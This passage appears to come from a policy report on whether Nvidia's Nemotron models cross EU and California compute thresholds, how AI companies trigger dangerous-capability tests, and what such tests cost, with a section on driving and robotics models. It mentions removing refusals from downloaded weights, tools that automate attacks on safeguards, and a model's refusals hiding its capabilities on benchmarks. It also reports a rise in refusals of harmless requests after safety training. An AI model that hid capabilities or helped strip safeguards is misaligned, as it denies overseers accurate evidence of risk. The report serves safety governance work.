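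### Two thirds of the way to the EU threshold

Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. At that size, a training run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens. Nvidia trained the model on about 20 trillion, 15 trillion for broad knowledge and then 5 trillion of higher quality:

6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The model card also gives the size of the collected datasets, 14.8 trillion tokens. A reader who used that figure by mistake would get 4.9 × 10^24. Counting chips could also mislead an outsider, because Nvidia did most of the arithmetic in a 4-bit number format, which its newest chips process several times faster than the usual format.

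Nemotron 3 Ultra is therefore probably below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, and far below California's. But Nvidia had already crossed the EU threshold by mid-2025 with an earlier model, the one on Epoch AI's list. So before Nvidia wrote that it had no frontier models in development, it had built a model that the EU presumes, based on compute alone, to be among the most advanced.

The total for Nemotron 3 Ultra depends partly on how you count the other models used to train it. After putting the model through ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models, each in one field such as mathematics or coding. Nemotron 3 Ultra then attempted tasks, and the specialist for each field scored its attempts token by token. Nvidia then repeated the process with new specialists built from the improved model.

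The Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train teacher models, but the usual case is a teacher that is separate from the student. Nvidia made its specialist teachers from the student and passed what they had learned back into it, so a regulator could argue that training them was a stage in training one model. With ten specialists in each of two rounds, each would have had to use about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary training on half a trillion tokens uses that much, so the specialists alone are unlikely to have brought the total that high.

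Nvidia also used other models to write training data. One was its own Nemotron 3 Super, which has 12 billion active parameters and trained on 25 trillion tokens. Others came from competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count the training of teachers like these, and that could change the result:

| What one counts | Estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
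|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | no |
| The same, if post-training made up 10 to 20% of the total | 7.3 to 8.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Pre-training of Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3 Super | 8.4 × 10^24 | no |
| The row above, plus Kimi K2.5 | 1.4 × 10^25 | yes |

The last row also shows a weakness in this way of counting. Kimi K2.5 was one of nine models that helped produce about 97,000 of the nearly ten million training examples Nvidia used in post-training. It makes little sense to add its whole training cost for so small a contribution, and a company that used many teacher models would exceed any threshold.

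The compute needed to write the data matters much less. Two small models produced 416 billion tokens of rewritten web text for pre-training. Even if the model that uses more parameters per token (12 billion) had written all of it, that would have taken about 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the main run's compute.

Nvidia is far more open than Meituan or Cursor. It released the weights, most of the data and the training recipes, and its model card links to a "Public Summary of Training Content", which the EU requires of every provider. Somebody at Nvidia has evidently worked through the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

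### What Nvidia tested

The benchmark table in the model card covers agents, reasoning, knowledge, conversation and long documents. It includes no tests of whether the model can help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously in dangerous ways. Nvidia may still have run such tests, since it refers readers to separate subcards for safety, bias and privacy. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* names safety as one area of reinforcement learning, and the list of training data includes sets on malicious code and on hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Training on these can teach a model to behave safely, but it does not measure how much the model could help an attacker.

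Simkin and colleagues had suggested two suitable tests. One was WMDP, a set of questions that indicates how much a model knows about making weapons. The other was a chemistry benchmark, adapted to check whether a model can design toxic compounds. Neither test's results are on the main card. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on several sets of chemistry problems, including ones it generated from databases of molecules, which makes the chemistry check more relevant. Simkin and colleagues also said that Nvidia uses Garak, its tool for finding weaknesses in language models, as a "highest-priority assessment" before release. Garak tries known tricks for making a model misbehave, so it mainly tests the safeguards.

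Nvidia's position on autonomy is harder to reconcile with its rules. Simkin and colleagues list four hazards for frontier models: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They do not include autonomous AI research or escape from human control, but they do recommend making models more predictable by restricting long tasks, web browsing and software tools. Ten months later Nvidia was promoting Nemotron 3 Ultra for "long-running agents" that plan, use tools and delegate to other agents. Its blog includes a tutorial on setting up automated research with the model. Nvidia could reply that a file of weights does nothing until a customer builds an agent around it, and Simkin and colleagues do distinguish models from complete systems. But a customer can build that agent in an afternoon, and only Nvidia could test the model before its release.

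Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller and newer model, has been tested more on dangerous requests. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), by Nvidia's partner Scale AI, reports its results on FORTRESS, a set of 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that look similar. Extra safety training cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 when it reasoned before answering, and from 56.4 to 38.1 when it did not. With reasoning on, the training also raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 8% to 12.5%. Scale AI reports that 15.3 is a better score than those of many leading models.

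That is an improvement for a company that runs the model as delivered, but it offers little protection against someone who downloads the weights and trains the refusals away. Scale AI used 27 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $186, to train another small Nemotron model to refuse most requests to profile people. Undoing such training may not cost much more.

### Why a chip company makes models

The Batch gives two commercial reasons for Nvidia to release strong open models. First, such models stop a few developers of closed models from dominating the market, which spreads AI use and demand for chips. Second, developers who build on models tuned for Nvidia's hardware are likely to buy more of it. Nemotron 3 Ultra fits this explanation. Its 4-bit format suits Nvidia's latest chips, it produced text about three times as fast as comparable open models in Artificial Analysis's tests, and its training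 data included more than a million examples of code for designing chips.

A laboratory that sells access to its model loses income when it gives the weights away. Nvidia can earn money whoever runs the model, so it has less to lose from an open release and more to lose from rules against one. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter in which 25 companies and organisations urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", as ComplexDiscovery reported. If Nvidia found that one of its own open models could help with a serious attack, the finding would strengthen the case for such restrictions. This does not show that Nvidia avoids testing for such risks, but it is a reason to want outsiders to test its models as well.

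The same motive encourages Nvidia to look for risks that worry its customers. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance on risks to businesses that use open models, introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). On 1 December, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of risk definitions, tests and training methods for these businesses. According to *助力AI管控* (IT之家, 2026), Cisco contributed tools for code security and protecting personal data, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is developing monitors to detect harmful intent inside them.

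Three of the four problems that Scale AI worked on under this guidance were unlawful profiling, wasted tokens and excessive trust in a model's answers. A customer would notice these through a lawsuit, a bill or a bad decision. The fourth, dangerous misuse, mainly harms people other than the customer. Nvidia has therefore given its customers newer and more detailed material on judging a model than it has published about its decisions to release one.

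Huawei also sells AI chips, and it trained its model Pangu Ultra on them, which showed potential buyers that the chips could handle a very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about two thirds more compute than the main run for Nvidia's "frontier-scale" model, enough to put Pangu Ultra just above the EU's threshold.

### The coalition behind Nemotron 4

Nvidia's next family of models may settle whether the company crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia is developing a Nemotron 4 model with 1 trillion parameters to challenge the best open models, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), which cites The Information. If a tenth of those parameters were active, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, training would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, fewer than Nvidia used last time. If only 32 billion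 were active, as in the equally large Kimi K2.6, it would take 52 trillion. Nvidia's engineers choose the number of active parameters and training tokens before training starts, so they can know well in advance whether the company will have to notify the Commission. Neither design would come near California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a pre-training run of ordinary length.

The first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. Nvidia is building it with "data, expertise and domain intelligence" from a group of companies called the Nemotron Coalition, according to its announcement of 1 December 2026. The coalition's larger aim is to train an open frontier model on Nvidia's cloud. So its members have publicly adopted a goal that Nvidia disclaimed in 2025.

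Nvidia would very probably count as the provider of such a model in the EU because it coordinates the work. It supplies the chips, runs the coalition and releases the models under its own brand. California's definition also points to Nvidia, because a partner that only sends data or advice has not trained anything. A partner whose own engineers ran part of the training on Nvidia's machines would be in a less certain position, for the same reasons Cursor was before SpaceX bought it.

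Once the weights are public, any member can train its own version. If a base model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the EU's one-third rule would let each member add almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP before regulators presumed that the member had become a provider itself. That amount is more than half of what Nvidia used to pre-train Nemotron 3 Ultra.

A partner can also affect a model's risks without using any compute. The coalition has recently added cybersecurity companies, and examples of how to find and fix software flaws may also help a model exploit them. Each partner knows what it contributed, but only Nvidia, which combines the data and trains Nemotron 4, can test the result.

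## Triggers that companies have written for themselves

Nvidia's rules set no test score for identifying a frontier model, so its staff have to use their judgement. Other companies have written more definite triggers, which are conditions that require them to start testing a model for severe risks. Magic uses a benchmark score, and Microsoft mostly uses training compute. Naver used the calendar until it changed its rules in July 2026.

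Most of these rules follow from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish how they would evaluate and reduce severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The twelve include the leading American laboratories, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Magic (a start-up building an AI software engineer), Naver (a South Korean search company) and G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi), but not Meituan or Cursor.

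| Company | What starts the tests | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | over 50% on LiveCodeBench | end of a training run | Magic must write a full set of dangerous-capability tests |
| G42 | benchmark scores no lower than those of an outside model already found safe | throughout the model's life | in-depth tests |
| Amazon | any new frontier model or major update | during training and before release | safeguards, if the model crosses a threshold |
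| Microsoft (2026) | frontier rules in law apply, or fine-tuning used over a third of the base model's compute | four points up to release, then at least every six months | general benchmarks, then deeper tests if the scores are high |
| Naver (2024) | three months pass, or performance rises sixfold | quarterly or sooner | a review of the risk of losing control |
| Naver (2026) | a service's field, breadth of use and likely impact | before or after launch | safety measures matched to the impact |

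### Magic's benchmark score

Magic calls its rules an AGI Readiness Policy, and Sequoia Capital describes the company's goal as automating AI research and coding "to solve safe AGI". But Magic's trigger is simple enough that even a company that does not see itself as an AGI developer could copy it. At the end of a training run, Magic's engineers test the model on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, and on private coding tests. If the model's scores pass set thresholds, the engineers must tell the company's leaders and board immediately.

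The 50% mark was a reasonable choice. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers still behind the leaders, lists a score of 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so Magic would have acted when its model was about as capable as one of the best models of that time. This comparison is approximate, because Sonnet's score applies only to problems from April and May 2024, and newer problems may be harder or easier. If a company used 200 problems, chance alone would also typically move a score near 50% by about 3.5 points, enough to put a model like Sonnet on either side of the mark.

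Once a model passes the mark, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards to its policy before it develops its models much further or releases them to the public. Passing the mark does not itself start the tests, and Magic's engineers could keep using the model inside the company in the meantime. This gap is serious because Magic wants AI to do AI research, which it lists among its four main dangers and which a model can do without outside customers.

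In December 2025, METR grouped Magic with companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model. This suggests, but does not prove, that Magic had never had to act on its trigger.

### G42's comparison and Amazon's standing rule

G42 relies partly on other developers' results. It first runs benchmarks related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. If its model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the danger level, G42 presumes its own model is below that level too. Otherwise it runs in-depth tests, in which staff use careful prompts, further training and software tools to overcome refusals and get the model's best performance. It may test a model made for Arabic or Hindi in that language.

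This saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive work, but it depends on another developer having tested a comparable model thoroughly and published enough about the result.

The parts of Amazon's policy that METR quotes contain no such first filter. Amazon evaluates new frontier models during training and before release, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve them. The evaluations test whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or automated AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, the development team adds safeguards. METR found that G42 had set conditions for halting both development and release, while Amazon had set them only for release.

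Amazon's rule depends on someone first classifying the model as a frontier model. A food delivery company that copied the rule might never apply it, because its own staff would have to make that classification.

### Microsoft's two stages

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out two stages of testing, the first of which takes fewer resources. In that stage, staff run benchmarks of six general abilities: general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning with tools, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as early signs of dangerous ones and hopes to replace the benchmarks with more direct tests later. A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to the second stage, where testers try to draw out its full ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to work alone on expert tasks.

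The first stage starts when a model falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, or when Microsoft has fine-tuned a model with more than a third of the compute that went into the base. If the base model's compute is unknown, Microsoft uses the Commission's fallback, a third of 10^25 FLOP. Under the compute rule, Cursor would have had to test Composer 2, because Cursor probably added about three times the base model's compute.

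Microsoft runs the first-stage benchmarks during and after pre-training, after post-training, and before release. The earlier version that METR quoted in December 2025 did not list the check after post-training. That check would have mattered for a model like Composer 2, whose makers expected reinforcement learning to change its abilities drastically.

After the second stage, Microsoft staff rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. A model rates high for autonomy once it can do several days' worth of general work, or can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as human experts. A company like Cursor would see that result as a product success, but at Microsoft it leads to further review and more safeguards before release. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it cannot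 bring the risk down to medium.

Microsoft also lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as dangers, but it is still working out how to test for them and has set no levels, so no test result can currently give a model a "high" rating for either.

The 2026 revision also aligned the framework's scope with the law. That makes it easier for staff to tell which models it covers, but it means the company's own trigger has the same blind spots as the legal thresholds. In June 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 and announced, in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), that it "matches leading models on key software engineering benchmarks". According to IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI Models Explained*, the model has 35 billion active parameters and Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

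6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If post-training made up 10 to 20% of the total, the figure rises to between 7.0 and 7.9 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold. Based on compute alone, the framework would not have required Microsoft to run even the first-stage benchmarks on a model it was comparing with leading models, though Microsoft could still have chosen to run them.

It made such a choice with a much smaller model. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released in July 2026, finds and patches software flaws as part of a larger scanning system. Only 5 billion of its parameters are active, so training would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) nonetheless describes four rounds of checks:

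- benchmarks of hacking ability in an isolated network
- automated attacks on the safeguards, drawing on more than a million conversations
- hands-on work by security experts
- a review by an outside assessor, which found no critical problems

The model's purpose seems to have prompted the tests, since Microsoft says it was cautious because this was its first model built specifically for cyber work. The card gives no risk rating under the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests counted as the second stage. They are still the clearest case among these companies of severe-risk testing on a model that compute thresholds would miss.

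### Naver's calendar, and what replaced it

Of these rules, only Naver's (2024) used the calendar as its main trigger. The company aimed to assess frontier systems every three months for the risk that people could lose control of them, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. It did not define such a rise. A model that already scores 20% on a benchmark cannot improve sixfold, because that would require a score of 120%. Naver suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator, which staff can at least check.

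On that reading, the growth clause would seldom have mattered. If a company's training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, Kumar and Manning's central estimate for growth in the total computing power used for AI, a sixfold rise would take about 15 months, and the company would have done five quarterly reviews by then. The clause would have mattered only if one new model used far more compute than the last. Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025 had a lower growth threshold, a fourfold rise in effective compute, but a longer review interval, six months.

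A calendar trigger suits a company that does not see itself as a frontier developer, because the review takes place even if nobody notices anything. But Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) dropped the three-month rule and does not contain the category of loss of control. Staff now ask whether a service operates in a field that Korean law treats as high-impact, how widely people will use it, and how much it could affect their lives and safety, economic interests or fair treatment.

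Naver explains that it now combines several models, its own and other companies', and that the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. The Korean outlet Edaily also reports a move away from a single standard based on performance. That reasoning is sound for harms that depend on how a service works, but assessing services is a poor way to discover what a model can do. An assessor could class a shopping assistant as narrow in use and low in impact even if the model behind it could help someone design a pathogen, and Naver would then mostly deal with problems after launch.

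In other ways the new framework is stronger. Since March 2026 an AI Safety Center has advised the teams that build services, and the board's risk committee still makes the final decision. The center and the committee could act on a warning, but the rules no longer require them to check whether a model has reached the frontier.

### A trigger that stays silent

Suppose Cursor had adopted a rule to run dangerous-capability evaluations whenever a new model beats its base model by at least five points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repair. The table applies that rule, and the same rule with a different benchmark, to the published scores of Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.

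| Benchmark and source of the base score | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain | Tests required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot's figure | 73.0 | 73.7 | 0.7 | no |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's figure | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure | 50.8 | 61.7 | 10.9 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench, Cursor's figure | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 | yes |

With Moonshot's figure for software repair, the rule would have required no tests, even though the model had become much better at command-line work, which is closer to what an intruder does on someone else's computer. Cursor would not have had to test anything until a later model or an outside complaint triggered the rule.

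An outdated benchmark can be worse, because it can prevent a trigger from ever firing. Kimi K2.5 scored 96.1% on a mathematics competition, so no model built on it could gain more than 3.9 points there, and a trigger that requires a five-point gain could never fire. A fixed pass mark such as Magic's is safer, because even a mediocre model will pass an old, easy benchmark and the company will test too early. Rules that compare one model with another, including G42's, are dangerous because when every good model scores about 95%, small differences in how staff run the test decide which one scores lower.

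Microsoft tries to avoid this by using only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. That would exclude GPQA, a science test that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists among commonly used benchmarks, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score above 90% on it. But staff must then keep replacing tests, which makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one.

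METR's template addresses the problem by combining several conditions. A developer may rely on less intensive tests only while its model scores below every chosen threshold on general benchmarks and on benchmarks for biology, hacking and AI research. The developer must also not have specifically trained the model on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the developer must begin full testing. Under this template, Nvidia would have had to ask whether Nemotron 3 Ultra's chemistry training alone required full tests.

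### How the written rules score

A good trigger is only one part of a policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve published policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each, giving quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for every score.

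Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

| Part of the policy | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

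Triggers belong mostly to the second row, where copying from others would help least. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used unmeasurable words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Copying would help more with governance, because a newcomer could borrow from other industries. Yet the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

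Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company might test carefully and describe it badly, or the reverse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

Some companies outside the best-known laboratories have policies as comprehensive as those laboratories' own. METR checked the twelve policies for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Microsoft and G42 had all nine, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, and Naver and Nvidia five each. METR counted earlier versions of Microsoft's and Naver's policies. Including an element is easy, however. Anthropic's policy had all nine but earned only a third of the available marks from Stelling and colleagues.

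Companies can also weaken their rules. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific without a clear justification. The log of changes at the end of Microsoft's 2026 framework shows that the company changed its scope. Naver explains why it turned to services, but not why it stopped the quarterly reviews.

### Who else looks

If a company has no trigger, or a poor one, an outsider might still test its model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known public grading of AI companies, covers nine firms: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Seven experts grade them on 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability evaluations. The index leaves out Meituan, Cursor, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver, G42 and Magic.

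The institute chose companies partly by their place on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. Meituan opened the preview of LongCat-2.0 thirteen days later, under a name that did not reveal its maker. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the day before Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra. The index appears twice a year, so a later edition could include both companies. But if the institute starts from a leaderboard, it can find a newcomer only after the company's model is publicly known, and it would never find a company that kept its model for internal use.

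Cursor's parent, SpaceX, also includes xAI, which the index's experts gave a failing grade. Their recommendations mention "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on AI research. Joining a company with a published safety framework therefore does not guarantee that anyone will test Cursor's next model thoroughly.

Other outsiders have looked at these models for different reasons. Artificial Analysis measured Nemotron 3 Ultra's general ability rather than its dangers, and Scale AI tested a smaller Nemotron model as Nvidia's partner rather than independently. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) is closer to what is needed because it studied severe risks across many developers' models. It could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone", above the safest category, for biological and chemical risks. However, it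 predates the 2026 models from Meituan, Cursor and Nvidia.

Government institutes have more expertise and can sometimes get confidential access. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* reports work with the American centre for AI standards and with institutes in Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom on the science of evaluation. This work is different from an institute examining a particular model. The main documents on LongCat-2.0, Composer 2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra report no such examination.

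Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. This limits assessments of LongCat and Nemotron less than usual, because a government institute could download the weights and test the models without asking permission. Composer is harder to examine because Cursor keeps the weights private, and an outsider who tests the model through the editor cannot remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them.

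### What a basic set of tests would cost

Many of the tools are public. The template by METR suggests the tests in this table, with scores from 2024 for comparison.

| Danger | Public test | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | LAB-Bench ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | human expert 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% |
| Biological weapons | BioLP-Bench (laboratory procedures) | average expert 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% |
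| Cyberattack | eyeballvul (finding flaws in code) | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

Companies can also test a model's weapons knowledge with WMDP, a question set that Nvidia recommends in its rules, and its hacking ability with Cybench. Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's Garak automate attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

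The computing costs little. If a company asked its model 5,000 questions ten times each, at 4,000 tokens per answer, the model would write 200 million tokens. That would cost $1,600 at the $8 per million output tokens that Microsoft charges for MAI-Thinking-1, according to IntuitionLabs. Hacking tests take longer because the model works through many steps. If the model read 2 million tokens, at $2 per million, and wrote 50,000 for each of 1,500 tasks, the set would cost $6,600. Two specialists for a month, at an assumed $25,000 each, would bring the total to about $58,000. This is roughly 0.4% of the $14 million in chip rental for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

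That sum pays for only the cheapest kind of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment. In the simplest, a developer compares benchmark scores with those of a model that others have already judged safe, which takes days. If the scores are too close, testers check whether the model can do the steps that experts think hold attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The most realistic assessments simulate much of an attack, for example by giving one group of novices access to the model and another group only ordinary resources. The Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests that the industry might run them periodically on representative models.

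A company near the frontier will probably need more than the inexpensive tests. In 2024, o1-preview scored within six points of a human expert on laboratory procedures, so a strong model today may well match the expert. Although a low score could have ruled out some dangers, a high score shows only that the company has to investigate further.

A low score can also mislead if the model refused to answer. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero in all three categories. But Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the finished model, which it had trained not to carry out offensive tasks. The zeros could reflect a lack of ability, a refusal or both. For this reason, OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse. Testing a version without refusal training takes extra time and requires people who know how to do it.

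Companies that give away their model weights, such as Meituan and Nvidia, also cannot rely on one of the two kinds of comparison that the Frontier Model Forum accepts as evidence that a model is safe enough. The first kind shows that a developer's model is weaker than one that others judged safe without any safeguards. The second shows that the model is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, provided the developer uses similar safeguards. These companies cannot rely on the second kind because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

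## Driving and robotics companies: Waymo, Tesla and Physical Intelligence

Most public tests for severe risks consist of questions or computer tasks. A company whose model steers a car or moves a robot arm may reasonably think these tests are not meant for it. Unlike Meituan or Cursor, such a company also has a safety problem it cannot ignore, because a bad output can injure someone within seconds. Waymo tests its cars extensively for this reason, but collision tests do not show what else a model can do.

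### From hand-built modules to one large model

Early self-driving cars and robots ran several programs in sequence. One found objects in the camera images, another predicted where they would move, a third planned a path, and a fourth converted the path into steering or motor commands. Engineers wrote many of the rules by hand and could inspect what passed between the programs, but each new kind of object or task took them more work.

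Language models gave robot makers a source of general knowledge. In 2022 Google's PaLM-SayCan used an unmodified language model to choose which of a robot's existing skills to use next. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a language model that also reads images and that Google had trained to produce robot actions directly. Engineers call a model like this, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, a vision-language-action model. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares the arrival of RT-2 to that of GPT-3, the 2020 model that could do many language tasks without special training for each.

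Robot companies build on general models mainly because they have little data of their own, and far less robot movement has been recorded than text written or pictures uploaded. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. It cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which one pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. But companies still fine-tune for the harder tasks and seldom show that a robot can transfer a skill to new objects or places.

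A company that builds on a general model also gets abilities it did not seek. A base model that can recognise a frying pan may also be able to answer chemistry questions, unless the robot training has erased that knowledge.

### Waymo's foundation model and simulator

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities and belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind. In 2024 its head of research, Drago Anguelov, saw "an opportunity to build a Waymo Foundation Model" that would combine ideas from driving and generative AI (Waymo, 2024). In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents EMMA, a research model built on Gemini, Google's general model. EMMA took camera images, the car's recent motion and commands such as "turn left", and output the points the car should pass through next.

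The foundation model Waymo described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained "using Gemini" to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the fast part finds room to pass, but the slow part can signal that the car should turn around. A third part uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

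These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones. Separate software then checks each path the smaller models propose. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, considers such checks essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he argued that rivals take on extra risk by relying on a single AI system from camera to steering wheel, because even models with trillions of parameters "still hallucinate".

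Waymo also adapts the same foundation model into a simulator and a "critic" that reviews drives and flags bad ones. This saves work, but a blind spot in the shared model could affect both the driving and the tests that should reveal it. The separate checking layer and the miles driven on real roads reduce that danger.

In February 2026 Waymo announced a more powerful simulator, the Waymo World Model, which it calls a "frontier generative model". Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and the simulator generates matching camera and lidar data. According to Waymo (2026), most simulators in the industry learn only from data collected on the road, while Genie's broader training lets engineers simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the street.

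The phrase "using Gemini" does not specify how close Waymo's driving model is to the frontier. If Waymo fine-tuned Gemini itself, the driving model started with the abilities of a frontier model and may have kept many of them. If Waymo only used Gemini's outputs as training examples, the model could be much smaller and weaker. Waymo's engineers know which it was, and they can also consult a sister company that tests Gemini for severe risks. Meituan and Cursor did not have that advantage when they trained their models.

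### Tesla and the AGI claim

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has made a much larger claim for his company than Wang Xing made for Meituan. On 4 March 2026 he wrote on X that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI", as Ekpotu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk*. He thought Tesla would probably be the first to do so with a humanoid robot. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) sets the post against Musk's earlier missed forecasts and Tesla's falling sales. The post is weak evidence of what Tesla's models can do, but it would make it hard for Tesla's directors to claim later that nobody had raised the possibility of AGI.

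The post referred to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Tesla's other large AI programme is its driving software. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a neural network that turns camera video into driving commands replaced much of the hand-written code. Tesla does not appear to have published parameter and token counts for either programme, so outsiders cannot estimate the compute as they can for Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

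Tesla could also come to depend on a frontier model without training one. Rivière and Denain report that Musk has described Grok as the future "orchestration layer" for Optimus. Grok would then plan the robot's actions, and other software would control its movements. Grok comes from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that trained a model with Cursor. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold.

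In that arrangement, SpaceXAI would have the legal duties of a frontier developer, and Tesla would be its customer. SpaceXAI could test Grok's answers about weapons or hacking, but it would need Tesla's robots to test which physical tasks Grok can do. Musk leads both companies, so they could share information easily, but each could still assume that the other was running the tests.

### Physical Intelligence, a shirt and an air fryer

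Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, wants to create a model that will "control any robot to do any task", according to its home page. That goal is about as broad as the usual definitions of AGI, but for physical rather than intellectual work.

Physical Intelligence's model π0.7, from April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Most of it is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 3 family, which reads up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". A smaller network, the "action expert", then produces the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model reads its inputs again.

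Besides words, the instruction can include an image, generated by a separate model, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. It can also specify speed and quality. Specifying quality lets Physical Intelligence train on clumsy and failed attempts, because the model learns which examples were bad and engineers can prompt it for good ones.

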